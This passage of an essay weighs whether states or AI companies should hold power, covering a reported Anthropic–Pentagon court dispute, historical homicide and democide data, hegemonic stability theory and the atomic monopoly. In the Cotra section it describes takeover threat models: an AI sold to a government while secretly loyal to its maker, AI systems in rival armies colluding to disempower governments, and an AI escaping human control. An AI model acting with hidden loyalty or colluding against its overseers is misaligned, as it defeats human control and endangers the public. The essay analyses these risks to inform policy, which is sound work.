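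On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

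The two courts also looked at different kinds of control. Lin found that once Claude is deployed, Anthropic cannot see how the Pentagon uses it or enforce its restrictions by technical means. The appeals court replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, and that the military can't keep using old versions forever. Both can be true, because an AI company's power over its government comes more from the government's need for the next version than from any secret ability to shut off the current one. That power grows as the technology improves and the government comes to depend on it.

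The dispute was not much like a disarmament. Hideyoshi took the farmers' swords, but the Pentagon stopped using Claude and tried to make its contractors stop too. It did not try to take Anthropic's models or prevent the company from training better ones. The Pentagon was also not moving toward an AI monopoly, since it turned to OpenAI and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers.

### Thompson and Smith on rival powers

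The technology analyst Ben Thompson thinks such a clash was bound to happen. In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, he argues that international law is fake because nobody can enforce it against a powerful state. In his view, the ability to coerce is what counts, and nuclear weapons matter because they limit what even the United States can do to a country that has them. Amodei had likened selling China advanced chips to selling North Korea nuclear weapons. If AI is that powerful, Thompson argues, Anthropic is building a power base that could rival the American military, and no state can accept such an independent power. He concludes that Anthropic must either leave decisions about the use of its models to Congress and the president, or expect the government to destroy the company or remove Amodei.

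Thompson agrees with those who think elected officials should make these decisions, but he calls his own argument more brutal and says it does not depend on anyone believing in democracy. He repeated the prediction in Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, during a later conflict over Mythos. Some people said the model was not powerful enough to justify drastic government action, and he replied that the next model would be, or the one after that.

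He does not want an AI monopoly, though his reasoning sounds like an argument for one. He expects AI to spread whatever governments do, thinks the best defense against AI is more AI, and favors models that anyone can download. In his account, the state must be stronger than any company but need not be the only one with powerful AI.

The economist Noah Smith, a friend of Amodei's, appeals directly to the state's monopoly of force in his Noahpinion post *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*. He argues that if a private militia could defeat the army, the government could no longer make laws or protect anyone, which is why Americans may own guns but not working tanks or nuclear bombs. Many people in the industry expect AI to become more powerful than all nuclear weapons combined. Smith writes that if one company controlled a superintelligence, its chief executive would be "the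 Emperor of Earth", and if several companies did, they would rule as warlords. He concludes that AI companies must either try to overthrow the nation-state or submit to its monopoly of force, and he recommends submitting.

This choice is too simple to describe the dispute that prompted it. Submitting to a state's monopoly of force requires a company to obey its laws, but not to sell it whatever it asks for. Anthropic declined a contract term, offered to help its customer leave, and took its complaint to the state's courts. Hobbes would have disliked the result, because he thought nobody should be able to judge the sovereign. But the United States divides its powers, so its monopoly of force does not belong to the defense secretary, and a judge who blocks his order is also exercising the state's authority.

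Smith's comparison with tanks also supports his argument less than he suggests. Governments forbid private armies to use tanks, but private companies build them. Krupp made guns for Germany and Vickers made them for Britain, and both states kept their monopoly of force because they decided who could fire the guns. A government could similarly license the production of AI. The comparison fails if a company can use what it builds before anyone can stop it. A company with a superintelligence might need hardly anyone to use it as a weapon, whereas a tank maker would need trained crews.

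### How a company could overpower a state

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) describes how this could happen in *Could a company overpower nations?*. She expects people to increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, for example by repairing software before attackers break in or by detecting fraud. Armies will need it against other armies. Cotra calls this dependence extremely precarious, because the AI systems running rival armies might not share human goals and could cooperate to disempower their governments.

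Cotra thinks it would be precarious even if the systems did what their makers wanted, particularly if AI greatly speeds up AI research. In the last couple of years, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another. But if AI makes research ten times faster, a three-month lead is worth thirty months of progress at the old pace. The leader's systems might then be so much better that nobody else's could defend against them, and people would have to rely on, in her example, Claude to protect themselves from Claude.

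Such a company could gain power over a government in two ways. It could sell the government an AI system secretly loyal to the company or its chief executive, and the police and army would then depend on that system. Or it could keep its best system to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the American military. If either worked, the company would have beaten the state in the contest Elias described.

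How likely this is depends on the size of the speedup and on how quickly rivals can copy or steal what the leader has learned. A company would also have to turn its superintelligence into physical weapons while the police could still reach its buildings, chips and power supply. Cotra thinks a fast enough takeoff could give it time, but she does not say how the company would hide the factories.

One remedy would be to keep several companies evenly matched. Cotra doubts that anyone could arrange this precisely, and a close race would leave each company less time for safety. She prefers two rules. The first would require companies to sell any model they use internally. The second would require them to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with controls to stop an executive from secretly changing this. Both rules would need outside inspectors.

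Cotra's rule on selling models conflicts with the case for keeping dangerous AI in few hands. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public so that defenders could use it first. As stated, the rule would have required the company to offer the model to everyone or stop using it. Governments could reduce the conflict by requiring companies to sell to vetted buyers only, including the government itself and rival companies, but those buyers could also use the model for attacks.

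### Property, and the number of suppliers

In a post that Noahpinion quotes, the policy analyst Dean Ball agrees with the government that private companies probably should not set military policy through their contracts. But the government had accepted Anthropic's terms, and if it regretted them it could have canceled the contract and said why. Instead it threatened the company with a designation meant for firms controlled by foreign adversaries. Ball thinks the threat shows every investor that the government will ruin a business that refuses its terms, which amounts to denying that private property exists.

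According to TBPN Digest's *Dean Ball* (2026), Ball wants the government to supervise the leading AI companies as it supervises banks, and to use the Defense Production Act to get priority access to computing in an emergency. These measures would give the state considerable power over AI companies without making it their owner.

Thompson could answer that property rights exist only because a state enforces them, so they cannot protect a company that has become stronger than the state. That is true, but it applies to a company about to become that strong, while Ball is discussing one that the government could still beat in an ordinary contract dispute.

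The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel goes further in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*. He, too, would have let the Pentagon walk away, and says he might have done so himself as defense secretary, since an army should not depend on a supplier that can cut it off. But he rejects the comparison between AI and a nuclear bomb, for two reasons.

AI is more like industrialization, which changed the whole economy, than like a bomb, which does one thing. Industrialization also led to chemical weapons and aerial bombing. Free societies restricted those weapons and uses without giving the government every factory. Patel would likewise ban destructive uses of AI, such as cyberattacks, and would also limit what the government may do with it.

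Patel's other reason is that AI has several suppliers, so a government that can contract with half a dozen competitors has little excuse for seizing the one that refuses. He concedes that if only one organization could build robot armies and superhuman hackers, and might take over the world with them, that organization should not be a private company, but he expects AI to remain much more competitive than that.

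Patel therefore disagrees with Thompson and Smith mostly about the future of the technology. If Cotra is right about a fast takeoff, Patel's concession applies. If Patel is right that almost anyone will be able to train models as good as today's best within a year of the leading companies drawing a line, no company will rival the state, but a great many people will have AI that can do harm. A ban on harmful uses would do little to stop someone like the angry teenager in Smith's example, who gets an AI agent to design a virus and have a laboratory make it.

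### Whether states will seize control, and whether they should

The historical precedent applies best to an AI company that commands something like an army. The lords, pirates and paramilitaries already had weapons and could use them to resist. AI companies have a general-purpose technology that might become a weapon, and their data centers depend on the state's electricity grid, permits and courts. A government can still make these companies obey with a fine or an injunction, so it has less need and less justification for disarming them than Louis XIII had for demolishing castles.

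Waiting is also risky, because a company's power might grow faster than the government's knowledge of it. Inspections like those OpenAI and Amodei have proposed could reduce this risk without the government seizing the company, and the government could take stronger measures if it found that a company was close to overpowering it.

When a state demolished a castle or melted swords into nails, nobody could fight with them again, including the state. But a government that seizes an AI company can use its models, as the Crown used the East India Company's army. Copies of the weights and the knowledge in researchers' heads may also survive elsewhere. Seizure could therefore make the government much more powerful without fully disarming anyone.

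Thompson's claim that no state can tolerate an independent power is mainly a prediction, and history supports only a weaker version of it. Britain tolerated a company with its own army for about a century, and Colombian politicians had reasons to tolerate paramilitaries. States tend to act when a rival threatens the people in charge more than it helps them, and sometimes only after a disaster. The American government fit this pattern in 2026. It reacted sharply when a company refused its terms, but did little to stop any company from building more powerful AI. If takeoff is fast, the government might no longer be able to take control by the time it wants to.

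Even a reliable prediction that states will seize control would not settle whether they should. Smith moves from what governments will do to what companies ought to accept, but a government can have a strong incentive to do something harmful. Justifying a takeover would require showing that the government would use AI more safely than a regulated company would, and that milder laws could not give the same protection. The Anthropic dispute gives some reason to doubt the first, since the Pentagon wanted fewer limits on Claude than Anthropic did. A state with no armed rivals can also become a danger to its own people. But one can fear this and still agree with Smith that no private company should be able to defeat the government, because a law is worthless against a company if nobody is strong enough to enforce it.

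## Whether strong states reduced violent death

Hobbes claimed, with little evidence, that people without a sovereign are far more likely to die by violence. Researchers have since counted wounds on skeletons, deaths that anthropologists recorded in the field, and killings in medieval court rolls. If Hobbes was wrong, the premise that a monopoly is less dangerous than what it replaces loses its main historical support.

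### Societies without states

The archaeologist Lawrence Keeley revived Hobbes's claim in *War Before Civilization* (1996), disputing a common view that people without states had lived peacefully. He calculated that a typical tribal society lost about 0.5% of its people to war each year. At that rate, war would have killed about two billion people in the twentieth century.

The psychologist Steven Pinker gathered more figures in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). War caused an average of 15% of deaths at 21 archaeological sites, judging by the skeletons, and 14% in eight hunter-gatherer societies. He put the share for the twentieth century at about 3%, even with genocides and man-made famines included. War killed an average of 524 people per 100,000 each year in 27 stateless societies, compared with about 60 worldwide in the twentieth century.

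The philosopher Karl Widerquist and the anthropologist Grant McCall distrust averages like these because the societies are not a random sample. In *Prehistoric Myths in Modern Political Philosophy* (2017), they show that recorded homicide rates run from 1 per 100,000 a year among the Batek of Malaysia to 1,018 among the Hiwi of Venezuela, so the average depends heavily on which societies are included. One study of thirteen foraging societies found that fighting between groups killed a median of 164 people per 100,000 a year. Only two of the thirteen had little or no such fighting. Adding eleven more peaceful societies that anthropologists had described would cut the median to 20. Widerquist and McCall don't think 20 is the right figure either, because the study had also left out some violent societies.

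The groups are also small. In a band of 500 people, one killing in ten years produces a rate of 20 per 100,000, about three times the world homicide rate in 2010. For the Hadza of East Africa, the rate is 40 if researchers include three killings by outsiders and 6.6 if they don't.

Anthropologists began to collect figures on violent death systematically only in the 1960s, when states had already reached almost everyone. Contact with a state could make a society more violent or more peaceful. About 60% of violent deaths among the Ache of Paraguay came from conflict with Paraguayans or other indigenous groups. Alcohol, which most hunter-gatherers get only through ties to a state, contributed to five of eleven murders among the San Ildefonso Agta of the Philippines. The Ju/'hoansi of southern Africa, by contrast, had a homicide rate of 42 per 100,000 until an outside police force arrived, and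 then murders virtually ceased. That change supports Hobbes more directly than any average does, though it occurred in only one small society.

Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg's *Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands* (2013) examined how people killed one another rather than how often. It listed all 148 killings recorded in the earliest good descriptions of 21 nomadic forager societies, which were drawn from a standard anthropological sample. Where the descriptions clearly identified killers and victims, 55% of cases involved one person killing one other. Men killed over a particular woman, to avenge a relative, or in response to an insult, and very few killings were over resources. The Tiwi of Australia accounted for 69 of the 148 killings, and for 38 of the 50 that arose from disputes between groups.

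These results count against the idea that nomadic foragers were constantly at war. They are weaker evidence against Hobbes, because he feared murder as well as war and because they include no death rates. They also cast some doubt on his explanation of violence, since jealousy and insult are closer to what he called competition and glory than to diffidence, the fear of attack on which his argument mostly depends.

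The economist Samuel Bowles, whose data supplied Pinker's figure for hunter-gatherers, replied in *Comment on Fry and Soderberg* (2013) that the sample made foragers look too peaceful. It omitted foragers who settled at rich fishing sites, some of whom fought a great deal. Every society in it was also under at least the formal authority of a state, which had probably suppressed some of the fighting. In Bowles's own 23 estimates, from excavations and living societies, conflict between groups caused an average of 14% of deaths. The average is 13% without the two estimates that included fights with people who were not hunter-gatherers.

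Settled and crowded societies seem to have been more violent than scattered nomads. Widerquist and McCall suggest that nomads could end a quarrel by moving away, while villagers with fields and stored food had to stay and fight. AI developers can't get away from their rivals either, so their situation is closer to that of the villagers than to that of nomads like the Batek.

### The first states

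Skeletons let researchers trace violence in one region from before states existed until long afterward. Baten, Benati and Sołtysiak (2023), in *Violence Trends in the Ancient Middle East between 12,000 and 400 BCE*, assembled records of 3,539 skeletons from seven countries. They counted people aged 15 or over who had weapon wounds or skull injuries above the line where a hat brim would sit, since blows tend to land there and falls usually cause damage lower down. By this measure, 323 people, or 9.1%, had suffered violence. Some survived, so the figure measures injury rather than death.

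Violence was fairly low in the Neolithic, when farmers lived in small, scattered communities. It peaked between about 4500 and 3300 BCE, as the first cities and proto-states formed. It then fell until about 1500 BCE, while kingdoms developed courts, written laws and long-distance trade. It rose again during a long drought, the collapse of several states and the growth of conquering empires such as Assyria.

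Baten and colleagues still found the peak and the subsequent fall when they adjusted for region, battle sites, royal burials, climate and weapons technology. The later rise is less certain, because only 65 skeletons date from the Late Bronze Age. About two-thirds of the whole sample comes from Turkey.

The fall in violence supports Hobbes only in part. In the adjusted estimates, the Early Bronze Age was more violent than the stateless Neolithic, and only the Middle Bronze Age was less violent. Capable states seem to have reduced a kind of violence that had increased alongside the first weak states. Baten and colleagues also think that Bronze Age rulers redirected some of their subjects' aggression toward foreigners, which would make a kingdom safer but not its neighbors.

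### Homicide in Europe since the Middle Ages

The best evidence that states reduced private killing comes from Europe. The criminologist Manuel Eisner collected about 390 local estimates of homicide from before national statistics began, drawn from more than ninety publications. Most depend on court records, and others on coroners' inquests or lists of banished suspects. Eisner (2003), in *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime*, gives these averages:

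| Period | Homicides per 100,000 people a year |
|---|---|
| 13th and 14th centuries | 32 |
| 15th century | 41 |
| 16th century | 19 |
| 17th century | 11 |
| 18th century | 3.2 |
| 19th century | 2.6 |
| 20th century | 1.4 |

The decline came at different times in different places. By the sixteenth century the average was 7 in England and 47 in Italy. Italy's rate was still 12 in the third quarter of the nineteenth century, and it did not fall below 2 until after 1950.

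Errors in the records are unlikely to explain a fall this large. Courts missed many killings, and in late medieval and early modern Amsterdam perhaps only a tenth led to a trial. Since prosecution later improved, the true decline was probably steeper than the table suggests. Better medicine, however, makes the fall in violence look larger than it was, because victims who would once have died now survive. In seventeenth-century Castile, 37% of victims died immediately. Even if modern doctors could have saved everyone else, a homicide rate of 41 would have dropped only to about 15, still ten times the twentieth-century average. Medicine also did little for the wounded before the late nineteenth century, when most of the decline had already happened.

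Our World in Data's *Homicide rates across Western Europe* (2026) still takes all its pre-1950 estimates from a table Eisner published in 2014, so his work remains the standard source. The site plots each estimate at the midpoint of the period it covers, which makes the curve look more precise than the records are.

It is harder to say how much states contributed to the decline. Europe already had states in the fifteenth century, when its average homicide rate was about the same as that of the Ju/'hoansi before the police arrived. Elias's theory that a growing monopoly of force and denser trade taught people self-control fits the general timing. But Eisner finds that coercion alone does a poor job of explaining the differences between countries. Some Italian cities had one police officer for every 145 inhabitants yet remained violent. The Low Countries became peaceful early without a strong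 central government, and England did so with a small army and few officials.

Eisner thinks trust matters more than force. People in northern Europe increasingly accepted the state as legitimate, while a deep rift divided Italians from their authorities. People who trust a court have less reason to avenge an insult themselves. A sovereign whose subjects merely fear it might therefore get less peace than the northern European figures would lead us to expect.

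### Killing by governments

Homicide statistics leave out most of the people whom governments kill. The political scientist R. J. Rummel tried to count them in *Death by Government* (1994). His term "democide" covers murder by a government, including genocide, massacres and deaths from deliberate starvation or forced labor, but not deaths in combat. His total for 1900 to 1987 was about 169 million, roughly four times his count of battle deaths. He attributed 62 million of these deaths to the Soviet Union, 35 million to Communist China and 21 million to Nazi Germany.

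World population averaged about 2.7 billion in those years, so Rummel's total comes to roughly 70 deaths per 100,000 people a year. That is well below Pinker's average for war in stateless societies, but well above the homicide rate of the Ju/'hoansi. Even if the true total was half as large, the rate was about 35, many times the homicide rate of a peaceful modern country.

Rummel's figures are very uncertain. He collected published estimates for each government, worked out low and high totals, and chose a figure in between. This works badly if the estimates are wrong in the same direction, and many of the Soviet ones were guesses made before the archives opened. The historian Timothy Snyder, who could use later research, concluded that Stalin's government deliberately killed about six million civilians, or nine million including foreseeable deaths from deportation, hunger and the camps.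 Snyder covered a shorter period and used a narrower definition, but that explains only part of the gap between his figures and Rummel's. Tomislav Dulić argued that Rummel had used unreliable sources for Yugoslavia and greatly overstated the killing there.

The death toll attributed to governments also depends on which deaths are judged intentional. Rummel at first left out the Chinese famine of 1958 to 1962 because he thought Mao had not intended it. In 2005 he changed his mind and added 38 million deaths, more than he had attributed to any government except the Soviet one. After he also raised his estimate for colonial rule, his total for the century reached 262 million.

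Less disputed cases show how dangerous a state can be. The Nazi government and its collaborators murdered nearly two-thirds of Europe's Jews. In Rwanda in 1994, the government and the militias it organized killed perhaps 70% of the country's Tutsi within months. Widerquist and McCall put the death rate that year at about 20,000 per 100,000 for Rwanda's whole population, some twenty times the rate among the Hiwi. No private feud has killed millions of people, although a single raid can also kill most of a small band.

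### Rare, very large wars

A long peace is weak evidence that states have made very large wars less likely. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 565 conflicts since the year 1 that each caused more than 3,000 casualties. The average gap between conflicts that killed at least five million people was 93 years, and the gaps varied widely, so sixty years without another one would not be unusual even if the risk had stayed the same.

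If the yearly risk never changed and such a war came once every 93 years on average, the chance of having none for sixty years would be

*e*^(−60/93) ≈ 52%.

So even if nothing had changed, a quiet period of that length would have about a 50% chance. The chance would fall to 5% only after roughly 280 quiet years. Cirillo and Taleb also adjust earlier conflicts to today's population, which makes many old ones count as much larger and shortens the average gap to 35 years. With that adjustment, sixty quiet years would still have an 18% chance.

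Cirillo and Taleb conclude that the data neither confirm nor rule out a change in the risk of war. The recorded average size of a large conflict is also probably too low, because a few enormous wars cause most of the deaths and the record may not contain the worst ones. They estimate that the true average is about twice as high. These problems don't cast doubt on the decline in homicide that Eisner found, since homicides are common enough for a trend to show up.

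Rare disasters also make it difficult to compare life with and without a state. Suppose, for illustration, that violence in a stateless society kills 300 people per 100,000 every year. A state cuts this to 5, but each year it has a 1% chance of starting a war or genocide that kills a fifth of its people. Its long-run average is then

5 + 0.01 × 20,000 = 205,

so the average person is safer under the state. But over a century there is a 63% chance of at least one such disaster. A historian who happened to study fifty years of the state's history would have a 61% chance of seeing none, and would report a death rate of 5.

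Someone who cares only about average risk should choose the state in this example, but someone who most wants to avoid the death of a fifth of the population might not. Pinker mainly compares averages, while the AI debate is largely about worst cases, for which history is a much weaker guide.

### Whether limits on rulers helped

Rummel thought the main cause of democide was unchecked power. He attributed about 138 million of his original 169 million deaths to totalitarian governments, 29 million to authoritarian ones and 2 million to democracies. Exaggeration alone probably doesn't explain this difference. Even if he overstated the killing by dictatorships fourfold and counted the killing by democracies correctly, dictatorships would still have killed about twenty times as many people as democracies did.

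Totals like these don't prove that limits on power prevented killing, because dictatorships also governed many more people and often arose during wars and revolutions. The political scientist Barbara Harff made a fairer comparison in 2003 by looking only at countries already in turmoil. Of 126 civil wars, revolutions and regime collapses between 1955 and 1997, 35 led to genocide or political mass murder. The risk was about three and a half times as high under autocracies as under more democratic governments. Autocracies may still have differed in ways she did not measure, but her result makes it less likely that turmoil alone explains Rummel's pattern.

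Elections and courts protect mainly the people who can use them. Britain was a democracy in 1943, when famine killed some two to three million people in Bengal, but Bengalis could not vote the British government out. Alexander Downes found in *Targeting Civilians in War* (2008) that democracies have been no less willing than other states to attack enemy civilians in long wars of attrition. The evidence that states constrained by elections and courts kill less is therefore much stronger for their own citizens than for foreigners and colonial subjects.

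Widerquist and McCall distinguish two versions of Hobbes's claim. The weak version is that violence is lower under states. They accept this for most modern states, even counting the wars and genocides of the twentieth century, but not for states throughout history. The strong version is that only a sovereign can keep violence tolerable, and they reject it because some stateless peoples have lived with very little violence. They add that even a large difference in risk may not determine where people would rather live. In 2011 the American murder rate was more than fifteen times Japan's, yet few Americans would have given up everything they had to become day laborers in Japan.

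The evidence supports only the weak version. Many states, especially in the last five centuries, greatly reduced private killing, and the most peaceful ones had their subjects' trust as well as a monopoly of force. Other states used their monopoly to kill millions. Eisner's figures therefore support a proposal for a new sovereign only if that sovereign would resemble the states the figures come from, with courts and voters able to restrain whoever holds the power.

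## Whether a dominant state keeps the peace among others

The states that reduced killing at home had police and courts, but nothing similar exists above states. The nearest thing to a sovereign over them has been a hegemon, a state much stronger than the rest. According to hegemonic stability theory, the world is more orderly when there is one. If so, one dominant country might be able to restrain AI developers in many countries without a world government.

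The theory began as an explanation of economic crises. In *The World in Depression* (1973), the economist Charles Kindleberger argued that the depression of the 1930s was so deep and long because no country took responsibility for the world economy. Britain had done so before 1914 but no longer could, and the United States was able but unwilling. Kindleberger concluded that the world economy needs a single country to stabilize it.

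### Who pays for order

*Hegemonic stability theory* (Webb and Krasner, 1989) explains Kindleberger's account, in which stability is a public good, meaning that countries benefit from it whether or not they help provide it. A small country knows that its contribution will hardly change the outcome, so it leaves the work to others. If every country is small or medium-sized, they all do this and there is too little stability. A hegemon receives so much of the benefit that it gains even if it does all the work. For example, it keeps its market open during recessions and lends to countries in a crisis.

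Suppose keeping order costs 10 and produces benefits of 30, which states receive in proportion to their size. A state that makes up half the world gets 15, so it gains 5 even if it pays the whole cost alone. A state that makes up a tenth gets 3, so it would lose 7 by doing the same. Any state that makes up more than a third has a reason to pay. If no state is that large, the world may go without order, even though the benefits would be three times the cost.

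This hegemon is much gentler than Hobbes's sovereign, because it pays for everyone and forces nobody. In *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, the political scientist Snidal (1985) separates this benevolent strand of the theory from a coercive one, in which the hegemon makes others contribute. Suppose the rest of the world is five states with a tenth each. If the hegemon charges them 2 apiece, they cover the whole cost and still gain 1 each. If it charges them 4 apiece, each loses 1 and the hegemon ends up with 25. Order is the same in both cases, so order alone does not show that the weaker states are better off. In *The Mysterious Case of Vanishing Hegemony* (1985), Russett argues that much of what the United States provided after 1945 particularly benefited the country itself and helped it keep control.

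The political scientist Robert Gilpin put more weight on security. In his version, countries may refuse an arrangement that makes them all richer if a rival would gain more from it and become a threat. A hegemon can accept such an arrangement because it is so far ahead, and it can bribe or force others to join. Rival governments could likewise reject an AI agreement that made both of them safer if one feared that the other would gain more from it and become a threat.

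Gilpin (1988), in *The Theory of Hegemonic War*, also explains why a hegemon's peace might end, taking his theory from Thucydides' history of the war between Athens and Sparta. In this theory, relations between states are stable while one state is clearly dominant, but a war over who will lead becomes more likely when economic or technological change erodes its position. Hobbes wanted every sovereign to settle the succession so that his death would not restart the fighting. Hegemons have no such arrangement, although the United States overtook Britain without a war between them.

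### Sharing the work

Snidal objected that the theory works only if states cannot act together, and he thought they often could. Suppose the hegemon in the example shrinks until it and two other states each have 30% of the total, while small states share the remaining 10%. None of the three would pay for order alone, because each would receive only 9. But if they split the cost, each pays about 3.3 and gains about 5.7. The former hegemon is then better off than when it was larger, when it gained only 5.

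The three large states might also pay for more order than the hegemon did. Suppose additional order would cost another 10 and produce benefits of 18. The hegemon would not buy it alone, since it would receive half the benefits, or 9. The three states would receive 16.2 together, so they could all gain by sharing the cost. This illustrates Snidal's conclusion that a hegemon's decline can improve the total outcome and distribute the costs and benefits better.

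Each of the three would still prefer to let the other two contribute. A state that managed this would keep all 9, while the other two would gain 4 each. Cooperation is easier if order collapses unless all three contribute, because they are then in a trust game, where no state can benefit without contributing. The large economies did not cooperate in this way in the 1930s, so a hegemon's decline can also turn out as badly as Kindleberger feared.

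The United States may not have declined enough after 1945 to test the theory. Its share of output among the OECD countries, a group of mostly rich economies, fell from 58% in 1953 to 40% in 1970, and Kindleberger, Gilpin and Krasner warned that the world economy would become less open and less stable. In 1989 Webb and Krasner reported that trade had continued to grow faster than output, although oil prices and exchange rates had been unstable. Bailin (2001), in *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony*, argues that a group of great powers had taken over the American role in the mid-1970s, as one would expect from Snidal's objection. But the American share then stayed at about 40%, and in the example a state that large would still provide order alone.

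Stone, Slantchev and London (2008), in *Choosing How to Cooperate*, call the theory "rather thoroughly discredited". They point out that it generalized from two cases, Britain in the late nineteenth century and the United States in the mid-twentieth, and that later tests on trade had mixed results. Keohane's argument that cooperation can outlast a hegemon was one of the main challenges to it. Stone and his coauthors still think the distribution of power matters. In their model, a very strong leader forms a small coalition whose members make demanding commitments, while a weaker leader forms a larger coalition whose members promise less.

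That result gives some support to a dominant leader for AI, since only a few countries can build the most powerful systems and the controls on them would have to be strict. If training became cheap enough for dozens of countries to build dangerous systems, getting all of them to join would matter more, and a dominant leader might be a disadvantage.

### Peace under American dominance

The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 left the United States as the only great power, a situation political scientists call unipolarity. In *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, Wohlforth (1999) argued that unipolarity would be lasting and peaceful. His reasons were that no state would start a long rivalry with the United States, because none could expect to win, and that the United States had the means and the motive to calm disputes among other important countries. He thought the main danger was that the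 United States would stop trying to do so. He also thought his argument was weaker for conflicts between a regional power and a smaller country without close American ties. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 fits that exception, if the world was still unipolar by then.

Monteiro, in *Unrest Assured* (2011), agreed that a sole great power has no other great power to fight, but pointed out that it can still fight other states. The United States fought four wars against other states between 1990 and 2011, over Kuwait, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, and was at war for 13 of those 22 years. Monteiro compared this with earlier periods by counting great-power years, one for each year that each great power existed. The last row of the table divides his count of wars by calendar years instead.

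| | Several great powers, 1816–1945 | Two great powers, 1946–1989 | One great power, 1990–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of great-power years spent at war | 18% | 16% | 59% |
| Wars involving a great power | 33 | 3 | 4 |
| Wars per 100 great-power years | 4.2 | 3.4 | 18.2 |
| Wars per 100 calendar years | 25 | 7 | 18 |

The result depends on whether wars are counted per great-power year or per calendar year. Before 1946 there were on average six great powers at a time, so each calendar year added six great-power years and made the rate per great-power year look low. Per calendar year, wars involving a great power were less frequent under American dominance than before 1946, but more frequent than during the Cold War.

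Monteiro's explanation does not depend on these rates. During the Cold War, a small country threatened by one superpower could often turn to the other. When there is only one great power, a small country that defies it has no comparable protector, so it has a strong reason to seek nuclear weapons. The great power then has a reason to attack before the country succeeds, and other countries see what happens to those without them. Iraq had already given up its nuclear program when the United States invaded in 2003. Two weeks after Baghdad fell, North Korea told the United States that it had nuclear weapons. Iran also sped up its nuclear program. Monteiro expected the United States to use force against Iran if necessary, as it later did.

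If the United States left the rest of the world alone, it would avoid such wars, but Monteiro thinks other countries would then fight among themselves. He had no direct evidence for this, because the United States had not withdrawn from the world since the Cold War.

Wohlforth (2012) reviewed the article and replied that the unipolar period was the most peaceful ever. No period since the seventeenth century had been safer, he argued, whether measured by the number of people killed in war or by a person's chance of dying in organized violence. He called Monteiro's measures a convoluted way to say "Iraq and Afghanistan". He also estimated that well over 90% of the casualties and costs of American wars since 1990 came from fighting insurgents in those two countries, a kind of fighting that a theory about relations between states does not easily explain. Monteiro answered that he had not compared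 unipolarity with other systems or claimed anything about how deadly recent wars were. Yet his article had called unipolarity the most conflict-prone system by at least two important measures.

Wohlforth has the better case on overall violence, but this does not show that American dominance caused the peace. The United States and the Soviet Union had avoided open war with each other for more than 40 years while neither dominated the world and both had nuclear weapons. Twenty-two years is also too short to show that the risk of very large wars has fallen, since Cirillo and Taleb found that such wars come decades apart on average. Monteiro could be right about why small countries resist a dominant power even if total deaths are low, and he identifies a danger that Wohlforth mostly left out of his original argument.

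### From a hegemon to an AI monopolist

The public-goods argument changes when the order prevents an AI catastrophe. Suppose that such order still costs 10 but is worth 200, because the alternative might be extinction. Any state that receives more than a twentieth of the benefit would then gain even by paying alone, so many countries would have a reason to act without waiting for a hegemon. But a country with a twentieth of the world's power could not make the United States or China stop building dangerous AI. Kindleberger's stabilizer had to be both willing and able, and higher stakes only make more countries willing. Scher and colleagues try to solve this by proposing a council of the two countries with the most power to stop others, which is a small version of Snidal's group.

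An AI monopolist might also be far stronger than the United States was after 1991. Monteiro's theory covers only unipoles, which cannot control other countries' behavior everywhere, and not hegemons, which can control other countries' behavior abroad. He thinks the United States could become a hegemon if it could destroy every other country's nuclear forces in a first strike, but he considers this unlikely.

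Superintelligence might make it less unlikely that one state could dominate the others. According to Rendall and colleagues, some analysts worry that AI could find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run a missile defense that stopped every incoming missile. The political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to defeat such efforts even if a superintelligence directs them. Others think spies would soon erase any lead.

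Rendall and colleagues argue that if a state gained a decisive advantage, it could take international relations from anarchy to hierarchy. They draw this point from an earlier chapter on AI and global hegemony, Tinnirello's *Offensive realism and the insecure structure of the international system*, which contrasts the hope that AI will overcome war and injustice with the strong likelihood that countries will use it for war. Offensive realism is the theory that states seek as much power as they can get because they can never be sure of one another's intentions. It gives little reason to expect a country to develop superintelligence for the benefit of all humanity, as Bostrom has recommended. Rendall and colleagues add that an AI system that escaped human control might itself end up at the top of the hierarchy.

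Other countries' weapons limit what a dominant state can demand. Monteiro lists eight nuclear powers besides the United States, and each could deter an American attack. In the earlier example, a country that can defend itself does not have to pay 4 for order that is worth 3 to it. An AI monopolist that could disarm everyone else would not face this limit. If it could not yet disarm them, it might face the resistance Monteiro describes, because the countries it shut out would want powerful AI of their own, and it would have to let them develop it or attack them. So the monopolist would be most likely to fight while others could still resist it, and they would have the least protection from it once it was strong enough to keep the peace.

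Past hegemons have also declined. If a state has half the world's power and the rest of the world grows 2% a year faster, the state's share falls to a third after about 35 years. If an AI monopoly instead let the state grow 2% a year faster than everyone else, its share would rise to two-thirds in the same time. The state could also forbid the technology others would need to catch up. Its continued dominance might prevent the kind of war Gilpin feared when a hegemon weakens, but countries it treated badly could no longer expect to outgrow it.

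## The American atomic monopoly and the failure of international control

The closest historical test of an AI monopoly is the American monopoly on atomic weapons, which lasted from the first US test in July 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. During those four years, American officials offered to hand the dangerous parts of the technology to an international body, but the offer failed. Some influential people urged them to use the bomb to stop anyone else from building one, but no such attack took place.

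### The Acheson-Lilienthal Report

In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes set up a committee on atomic energy under his deputy, Dean Acheson. The committee recruited five consultants: David Lilienthal, who had chaired the government's Tennessee Valley Authority; the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer; and executives from General Electric, Monsanto and New Jersey Bell. Seven weeks later they finished *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians call the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

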